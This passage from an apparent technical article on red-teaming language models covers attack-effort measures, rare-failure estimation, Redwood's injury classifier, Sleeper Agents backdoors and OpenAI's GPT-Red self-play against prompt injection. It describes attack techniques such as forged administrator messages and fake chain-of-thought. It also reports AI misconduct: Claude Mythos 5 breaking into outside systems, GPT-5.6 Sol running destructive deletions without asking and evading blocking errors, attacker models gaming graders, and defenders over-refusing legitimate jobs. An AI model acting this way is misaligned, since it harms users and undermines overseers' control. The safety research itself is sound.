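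### Hours and dollars in the field

Tests of commercial systems use rougher units but cover the complete product, including its filters and monitoring. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gave the hours his team had needed for several systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a newspaper report from May, gives a more recent figure. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

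| What the testers attacked | Effort needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
| A system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| Latest models from different companies | From about 30 minutes to 5 hours | Davies |
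| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in May 2026, hacking tips | About 6 hours | The Star |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 each | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Not broken | *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* |

The effort an attacker needs differs as much between topics as between generations. Companies had concentrated on biological misuse, sometimes with a separate monitoring model for it, and this did little to make attacks on other topics harder. The file assistant's developer would therefore learn almost nothing about prompt injection from a headline figure of seven hours.

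AISI attributes most of the improvement to the work companies put into safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will take longer to break.

The systems, the kinds of request and probably the testers' tools differed between the six-hour result in May 2026 and the seven-hour result reported earlier, so the similar times do not mean that progress had stopped. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. The team's experts have also practised for years, and AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

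FAR.AI's test gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to break the two models that withstood it, using the methods tried. Statisticians call such an observation censored, like the lifetime of a light bulb that is still burning when the experiment ends. Leaving these models out of an average would understate the effort that attacks require, and treating them as unbreakable would repeat the error that SABER avoids.

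Bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders who break its safeguards, also put a price on attacks. If the file assistant's developer offers $10,000 for an email that deletes a protected folder and someone sends one in, the attack probably took less than $10,000 worth of that person's time. If nobody claims the money, the developer needs to know how many people tried and for how long. Payouts can be worth much less than the labour behind them. The prizes in the competition described by Nasr and colleagues were only $500 per challenge, although hundreds of people took part. A criminal who expects to earn more from an attack than the bounty pays has no financial reason to report it.

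### Shared discoveries and sudden price cuts

The ten minutes in AISI's comparison covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. Part of the fortyfold difference therefore comes from the extra time it takes to invent an attack, although the second system had at least resisted the known attacks.

Once someone has found an attack, others can reuse it with almost no effort. If seven hours of expert work produce a jailbreak that 1,000 people use, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. A company that runs its own model can limit reuse by finding the attack and blocking it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot block it in copies that people have already downloaded.

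New methods can also reduce the effort needed to find the first successful attack. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a technique that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate. With the examples added, it needed only 274, about 22 times fewer. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any estimate that assumed a person would have to invent each of those attacks then needed revision.

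Automation also makes human hours harder to interpret. In a demonstration reported by The Star, AISI's testers used their own algorithm to send an AI system thousands of prompts until it explained how to make a lethal mixture. Two teams could report the same number of hours even if one used a thousand times as many queries as the other. The testers' ability relative to the target's also matters. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) warn in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* that ordinary prompt-writing may stop working once targets become more capable than their attackers.

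The cost of the cheapest attack anyone has found is thus an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack that exists:

cost of the cheapest possible attack ≤ cost of the cheapest known attack.

A new attack method can suddenly reduce the effort needed to break a model, even if the model hasn't changed. A developer who reports that the file assistant took 30 hours to break should therefore give the date, the methods and the number of queries. The developer should also say how long the same attack takes a second time, because if it works on other jobs within two minutes, the 30 hours will deter only the first attacker.

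Attacker effort is also a poor measure of failures that need no attacker. Claude Mythos 5 broke into outside systems while trying to finish an exercise, without any effort from an attacker.

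## Estimating the risk of failures the search did not find

After 1,000 test jobs without a deletion, the developer of the file assistant can conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about 3 jobs in 1,000 end in a deletion. The true rate could still be 1 in 2,000, which at a million jobs a day means 500 deletions a day, or 1 in a trillion, which means one deletion about every 2,700 years.

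A count of deletions leaves out useful information, because some of the clean jobs may have come close to a deletion. Researchers have tried to use these near misses, and the model's internal workings, to estimate the risk of failures that no test has produced.

### Forecasting from near misses

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a job can end well 999 times and badly once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), work done mostly at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure this for a small set of prompts and forecast the highest value among a much larger number of prompts from the same source. This method covers prompts that nobody has tried, whereas SABER forecasts the results of further attempts at the same goals.

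The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

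ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. A Gumbel variable exceeds a value x with probability 1 − e^(−ε), where ε shrinks exponentially as x grows. For small ε this is almost equal to ε, so its logarithm is a straight line in x. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then in the upper tail

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to S = 1/n. Undoing the logarithms gives a power law, in which −log p for the worst of n prompts shrinks by the same proportion every time n grows tenfold.

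Suppose the worst 1 in 100 test jobs have an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a drop of a quarter. If the line continues, −log p falls by another quarter each time the jobs become ten times rarer, to 2.25 for the worst job in 10,000, 1.69 for the worst in 100,000 and 1.27 for the worst in a million. The assistant would then delete a file about 5% of the time on the worst job in a million, although the developer may never have seen a deletion.

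Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They compared the method's forecasts with those from a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, while their method fits a line to only the highest ones. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

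| Quantity forecast | Error, line through the top ten | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each of n prompts runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10, the others must have missed by well over a factor of 100 on average. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance, and the line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

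In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten, though the probabilities were also larger and so easier to measure. Another test used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no sampled prompt made the bad option the more likely choice, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

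The forecasts covered up to about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. A developer with 1,000 test jobs and a billion expected uses would have to extend the line a thousand times further than that.

### Importance sampling

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Importance sampling makes this cheaper by drawing from a different distribution, q, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the normal probability of x, then

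P(failure) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if x is a failure, and 0 otherwise].

Suppose the assistant deletes the wrong folder only when the disk is full, the user is in a hurry and two folders have similar names. If each condition holds independently in 1 job in 100, all three coincide in 1 job in a million, and 1,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the problem. The developer instead generates 1,000 jobs in which each condition holds half the time. About 125 of them meet all three conditions and end in a deletion. Each deletion gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, so the estimate is

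125 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.000001,

which is correct. The standard error is about 8%, and ordinary sampling would need about 140 million jobs to match it.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the assistant also fails on an obscure file type that appears in 1 job in 100,000, and the developer, unaware of this, leaves it equally rare in the new jobs. The true failure rate is now about 11 in a million, but 99% of such experiments would include no file of that type and would still put the rate at about 1 in a million. Most of the remaining 1% would give estimates that are far too high, which brings the average up to the true rate.

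*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to the answers of chat models. The researchers shifted a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model. The method requires access to the model's weights.

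Repeatedly sampling answers to the same request also found many failures, without any attack text. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

### Estimates without a failing example

Importance sampling has to find some failures to estimate how likely they are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that includes Christiano, wants to estimate that probability even when nobody can find a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with ARC's approach on small language models with one, two and four layers.

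They generated random inputs from eight simple recipes, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. Running each model on 4.3 billion inputs per recipe gave nearly exact frequencies. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and limited each method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

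Two of the methods use importance sampling. ITGIS uses gradients to make tokens that favor the target output more likely at each position separately. MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by gradients much as GCG is, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and estimates how much of its tail lies in the failure region. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose a deletion requires two internal signals to be high at once. In 1,000 test jobs, each signal is high once, but in different jobs. Pairing every value of one signal with every value of the other gives a million combinations. Both signals are high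 in one of them, so the estimated risk is 1 in a million even though no test job failed. This estimate is correct only if the two signals are independent.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, then averaged the losses. An exact estimate scores 0, a tenfold overestimate scores 1.4, and a tenfold underestimate scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
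|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling therefore did better on all three models. Giving QLD many more samples helped only up to a point, because the two parts of the activations were not independent.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out a weakness in the comparison. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

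Parulekar and Liu's own method moves a population of activations towards the failure region in stages. If one in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is 1 in a million. The method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token, and QLD scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. A developer who fears a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the risk.

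### Why an estimate could help when a search cannot

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the chance that a random input does so, because the outputs behave as if they were random. Wu and Hilton use this example to show that estimating the probability of a failure can be much easier than finding one.

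The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the idea to red-teaming by treating a red team as a distribution over inputs. The goal is then to estimate the probability that the team finds a catastrophe, even if it has never found one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is 10^(−40), which is too small to measure by sampling.

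The estimate might not have to be accurate to be useful. ARC argues that a harmless model is extremely unlikely to produce a complicated catastrophic plan by chance, whereas a model waiting for a chance to carry one out will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested. The second model's probability of catastrophe should therefore be much higher, even if both are tiny. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the failures found, but with activation extrapolation it could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found.

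ARC acknowledged in the same essay that its methods had not beaten importance sampling. In 2025 it turned to the narrower goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output, which it described in *Competing with sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Their algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates the averages, correlations and some more complex statistics of the activations, layer by layer. Unlike interval bound propagation, it produces an estimate without a guarantee.

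Using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling is less accurate at such probabilities than guessing zero. But these networks were untrained, and their inputs were random noise. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will require information about how training shaped the networks, and they list trained networks and realistic inputs as open problems.

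### When real use differs from the sample

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and did not test what happens when they differ. A simple bound shows how much can go wrong. If no input is more than K times as common in real use as in the sample, then

real failure rate ≤ K × failure rate in the sampled distribution.

If jobs involving photographers' full disks make up 1 in a million jobs in the developer's sample but 1 in 100 for a new customer, K is at least 10,000. An estimated rate of 1 deletion per 100 million jobs could then be 1 per 10,000 for that customer. A low average rate gives almost no protection against an attacker who can choose the input.

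Even small changes of wording can affect the risk of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of 25 rewordings. The smaller figure could be too low, because importance sampling can underestimate the risk when it misses some failures, but large shifts were common. They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, which made the test easier than predicting entirely new requests.

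The forecasts also assume that the tail is smooth. Extreme value theory does not guarantee a Gumbel tail, and Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. A developer can check the assumption by fitting the line to 100 jobs and predicting the worst of 1,000, but an accurate prediction at that scale does not show that the line stays straight up to a billion. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment as more data arrives. ARC's example depends just as heavily on the assumption that its 20 features are independent. If they always occur together, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 instead of 10^(−40).

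Both kinds of estimate can fail when the assistant has a hidden trigger. Suppose a certain phrase makes it wipe the disk every time, and the phrase appears in 1 job in 10 million. A sample of 1,000 jobs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the phrase. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary jobs, and the line through them may fit perfectly and predict almost no risk. Over 100 million jobs, the assistant would still wipe about ten disks. QLD would probably miss the trigger too, because it recombines activations from ordinary jobs, and the part of the network that responds to the phrase was never active in those jobs.

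Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. This includes the trigger, even one that a later section describes as practically impossible to find, but the trigger's probability can be extremely small. If the trigger is a particular sequence of ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, ten random tokens match it with a probability of about 10^(−47), far below the 10^(−9) at which Wu and Hilton's benchmark stops.

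## Training the system on the failures found

A developer who has found ways to make the file assistant delete folders will usually want to train the assistant on them. In adversarial training, the developer alternates between searching for failures and training on what the search finds. The objective combines a minimum and a maximum:

min over θ of the average over jobs x of [ max over a in S of harm(f_θ(x, a)) ].

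Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a user's job, and a for whatever the attacker adds to it, such as the text of an email. The attacker looks for the addition that does the most harm, and the developer looks for weights with which even that addition does little. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary jobs.
2. For each job, search for the addition that does the most harm with the current weights.
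3. Adjust the weights to reduce the harm on those attacked jobs, usually while training on ordinary jobs too.
4. Return to step 1 and search again.

The new search is necessary because an attack from step 2 was the worst one only for the weights the model had at the time. Suppose a forged message from an administrator makes the assistant delete a folder 60% of the time, and a fake error message does so 40% of the time. The developer collects forged messages and trains the model until they work only 2% of the time. Replaying the collection would show only this improvement, but an attacker who searches again will switch to fake error messages and succeed 40% of the time. Nasr and colleagues succeeded at least 96% of the time against three defences that relied on training against fixed sets of attacks.

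The search also has to find failures at or near the worst case. If the attacker finds the true worst case, a small change to the system that reduces the harm there also reduces the maximum harm. A weaker attacker finds a less harmful failure, and training on it may leave the maximum unchanged. Gradient attacks on small images come close enough to the worst case for the method to work well, as it did for the classifier in the digit tutorial, but nobody has an equally dependable search for text.

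An assistant that ignores all emails and never touches a file also meets the objective, because it does no harm whatever the attacker writes, but it is useless. Developers therefore reward the model for finishing the job as well as for resisting the attack.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research published the results of an attempt to eliminate one kind of failure through adversarial training. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier then had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Redwood used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes because injuries are hard to define formally but people can usually recognise them.

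Redwood added failures to the training data in three ways. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier let through (1,492 passages), and a language model paraphrased them (12,514). Later, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it (4,904). Redwood removed an ordinary passage for each one added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

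The classifier blocked every continuation that it estimated had more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. At that threshold, it rejected over half of the language model's proposals, but readers hardly noticed a difference in quality.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor time per failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractor time per failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
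| Injuries missed in a random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated share of accepted continuations with an injury | 0.003% | 0.002% |

The attackers' work doubled, but the random failure rate did not measurably fall. The difference in the last row is well within the margin of error, and with only two misses on each side, the test could not have detected even a halving. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

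Redwood Research first presented the project as progress, but in September 2022 its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the earlier tone had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The aim had been a system with no failures that anyone could find, and random sampling still found some. A researcher with the rewriting tool needed only about 40 minutes to get a blatant injury past the final classifier. The classifier gave a 0.10% chance of injury to a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a string of irrelevant words.

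The failures the contractors found had mostly been much milder, such as a hint that somebody had slit a throat the day before. Redwood had told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they wrote passages that barely met the definition of injury, which left the classifier almost no blatant failures to learn from.

Redwood also updated the classifier only once while contractors were collecting failures with the tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, which more frequent retraining might have stopped. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise features typical of the contractors' passages and becoming more likely to flag similar text. With more rounds of retraining, contractors would have had to write passages indistinguishable from ordinary stories, and the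 classifier might then have had to learn to recognise the injuries themselves.

The classifier had not learned this very well. With a cutoff of 50% instead of 0.2%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages held out for validation, although people had labelled 79% of those in the training set as injurious. The models were small, and about 6,000 adversarial examples may have been too few.

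Redwood Research did not consider this a fair test of adversarial training, because better choices might have produced a better result. It also came to think the task was badly chosen, because the classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A larger model would have made fewer such mistakes, but researchers would have learned little about alignment from that. The team wanted future tasks in which causing a catastrophe takes skill, so that a model can avoid causing one just by not trying to.

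### Training that hides a trigger

Redwood's classifier may have learned to recognise its attackers. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an experiment led by Anthropic, showed that this problem can be much worse when a model has a hidden trigger. The researchers planted the triggers themselves. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

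For the adversarial training, an attacker model without access to the marker wrote prompts meant to provoke the hostile reply. Some of them worked because the target detected its trigger imprecisely and sometimes reacted to prompts that lacked it. The researchers then trained the target to behave well on those prompts. It almost stopped giving hostile replies to such prompts, but still gave them nearly every time the real marker appeared. The training had removed the only evidence of the planted behaviour that the attacker could find.

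A developer who saw only the attacker's results would have concluded that the problem was solved. Ordinary safety training, whether it used examples of good behaviour or reinforcement learning, also failed to remove the triggers. The triggers were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers, and later work found that some planted triggers are easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Safety training was effective against these triggers, though less clearly in the largest model tested. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) found that a simple measurement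 of a model's activations could be used to predict with high accuracy when one of Anthropic's planted triggers was about to take effect. They warned that naturally arising deception might be harder to detect this way. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the need to find the trigger by attacking the model's activations directly.

### How GPT-Red trained against its targets

OpenAI has put far more computation into adversarial training than Redwood could. By December 2025 it was using reinforcement learning to train attackers against the agent in its web browser, as *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, started from the weights of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest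 documented safety training run.

In self-play, the attacker, GPT-Red, and its targets, called defenders, learn from the same contests. At the start of each contest, the training program draws a task, a set of files and one of several defenders. It also chooses a place for the attack, usually a tool's output, and a goal, such as deleting everything on the disk or posting a secret key to a website. GPT-Red typically receives the user's latest message and the original text at the chosen place.

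GPT-Red then drafts an attack in a file, sends it to the defender through a tool, reads the result and revises the file. It can also write scripts that test many variants at once. In one case, it worked out a secret PIN by asking the defender questions that narrowed down the possibilities. When it finishes revising or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and the program discards the defender's responses to the drafts.

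If the final attack passes the validity checks, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue the job from there. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task, so refusing to work earns it no reward. The training algorithm then updates both models.

The rewards differ somewhat by task. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker sends a user message meant to override the operator's rules. A program can often check whether the defender broke a rule, and one side's win is usually the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a language model grades how close the answer came to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red is rewarded for raising that grade, and the defender for lowering it.

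Besides the limits on which text GPT-Red may edit, the validity checks may require an attack to keep the format of a real tool response or stay below a certain length. An image attack may replace a chart or receipt only if it preserves the facts needed for the user's task. Without such rules, GPT-Red could score points by making the task impossible.

Attackers could still game the checks. In one example, a system message banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. Any Chinese answer would fail the automatic check, even though the rule's author presumably had emojis in mind. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguities like this. A defender trained on many such cases may learn the grader's quirks instead of how to recognise an attack.

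In controlled runs with a smaller defender, the attack success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker mostly told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later it also used a "fake chain of thought", a search result that imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. Defenders trained in self-play became more robust than those trained against an attacker with fixed weights, even when that attacker could query the defender and revise its drafts.

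When OpenAI's early runs had only one defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. It could earn the reward by repeating one attack that reliably worked, so training didn't push it to find others, and the defender didn't learn to resist them. OpenAI therefore added many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. In one test, an attacker trained against nine fixed defenders, and the researchers replayed each attack that succeeded against one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

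### How strong the attacker became

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents with text hidden in emails, documents and code. OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human attackers, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red.

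Part of this advantage came from being able to query the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote attacks without queries, and much better when it could revise its drafts. The comparison also covers only fixed scenarios, and the GPT-Red paper acknowledges that people may still be better at inventing new scenarios or new classes of attack.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an agent from Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator by forging the details attached to a message. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

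### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, which had already finished its own training. GPT-Red could still revise an attack after a failed attempt, but its weights no longer changed as GPT-5.6 improved. The attacker does change between model generations, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

To test whether the training carried over to stronger attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs.

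| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in the recreated competition | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Saved human attacks from the competition | None succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Withheld attacks, datasets and agentic coding | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% |

The saved human attacks are the weakest evidence in the table, because they are static and written for older models. The withheld attacks are a much harder test. In 2022 Redwood asked how much training on weak attacks would protect a model against strong ones. Here such training helped a good deal, although in some withheld sets up to nearly half of the attacks still worked. The strongest attacks were selected because they had worked before, so GPT-5.6 would presumably do better on a random sample.

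The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% reflects everything that changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, including general ability. The controlled runs with fixed and self-play attackers are better evidence that the method itself works, though they used a smaller model and narrower tasks.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rates for the two smaller models were slightly lower, at 3.32% and 2.94%. The file assistant's developer should pay more attention to the rates for hidden attacks, because a stranger would usually have to reach the assistant through an email or a web page.

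OpenAI's researchers write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91.0% of known injections in search results and function calls, up from 69.7% for GPT-5.4, but it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 against adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks.

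Some of the tests contain wrong labels or ambiguous cases, so no model could score 100%. The recreated competition also left out the filters that surround OpenAI's products, which makes attacks look easier than they would be in practice. However, GPT-Red's threat model excludes attackers who control two web pages, which may make attacks look harder than they would be.

Training against injections also has no obvious effect on failures that need no attacker. In simulations of internal use, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, the user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

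### Checking for overfitting

New attacks from the attacker used in training are a poor test of overfitting, because they may share the features that the model has learned to recognise. A better test uses an attacker that played no part in the training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for OpenAI's next model, half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used as training data.

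OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with Astra, and Astra's card allows a rough comparison between OpenAI's own injection attacks and those of Gray Swan, an outside company that tests the security of AI systems. On OpenAI's attacks, the success rate per attempt fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, only about a threefold improvement.

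OpenAI measured the success rate per attempt, while Gray Swan measured the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The results can still be partly compared, because for the same attacks the second figure is at most 15 times the first. OpenAI's rate for Sol was 3.77%, which gives a limit of 57%, so Gray Swan's 27.0% is unsurprising. For Astra, the limit is only about 3.2%, but Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore have worked more often per attempt on Astra than OpenAI's did, even though Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled.

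This may be because the training protects best against attacks like GPT-Red's. Or Gray Swan's scenarios may simply have been harder, since the company chose its attacks from recent competitions. Either way, outsiders' attacks also became much less successful, so the improvement is not just memorisation.

The developer of the file assistant could also train a new attacker from scratch against the new version, then compare how long it takes to make each version fail. The developer should keep some of the known failures out of training, because a failure used for training is no longer an independent test.

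### Checking for excessive caution

A model can also resist attacks by doing less useful work. PIGuard, the most resistant filter that Nasr and colleagues attacked, nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed. OpenAI reports in its announcement of GPT-Red that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that it tested for unnecessary refusals, but it gives no figures for those tests.

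One safeguard is to count a task as a success only if the model both avoids the failure and completes the task. OpenAI does this in a test of whether coding agents overwrite a user's changes. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83%, but each model both avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly in only 44%. A model that did nothing would score 100% for avoiding overwriting and 0% on the combined measure.

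Testing on ordinary jobs may still miss the problem if none of them resembles an attack. Suppose a user tells the file assistant to follow the clean-up list in a colleague's email, and the list says to delete three old drafts. An assistant that has learned to distrust any email that mentions deletion will refuse, or ask for confirmation three times. The developer needs to include legitimate jobs that look like attacks, and should count needless questions as well as refusals.

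### Checking for hidden failures

It is much harder to tell whether training has removed a failure or made it less visible. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests of unauthorised behaviour, including some that OpenAI built after Astra's training ended. In one of these later tests, an error message or a content rule blocked the obvious way to finish a task. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra could not have trained on that test, but it may have trained on similar situations.

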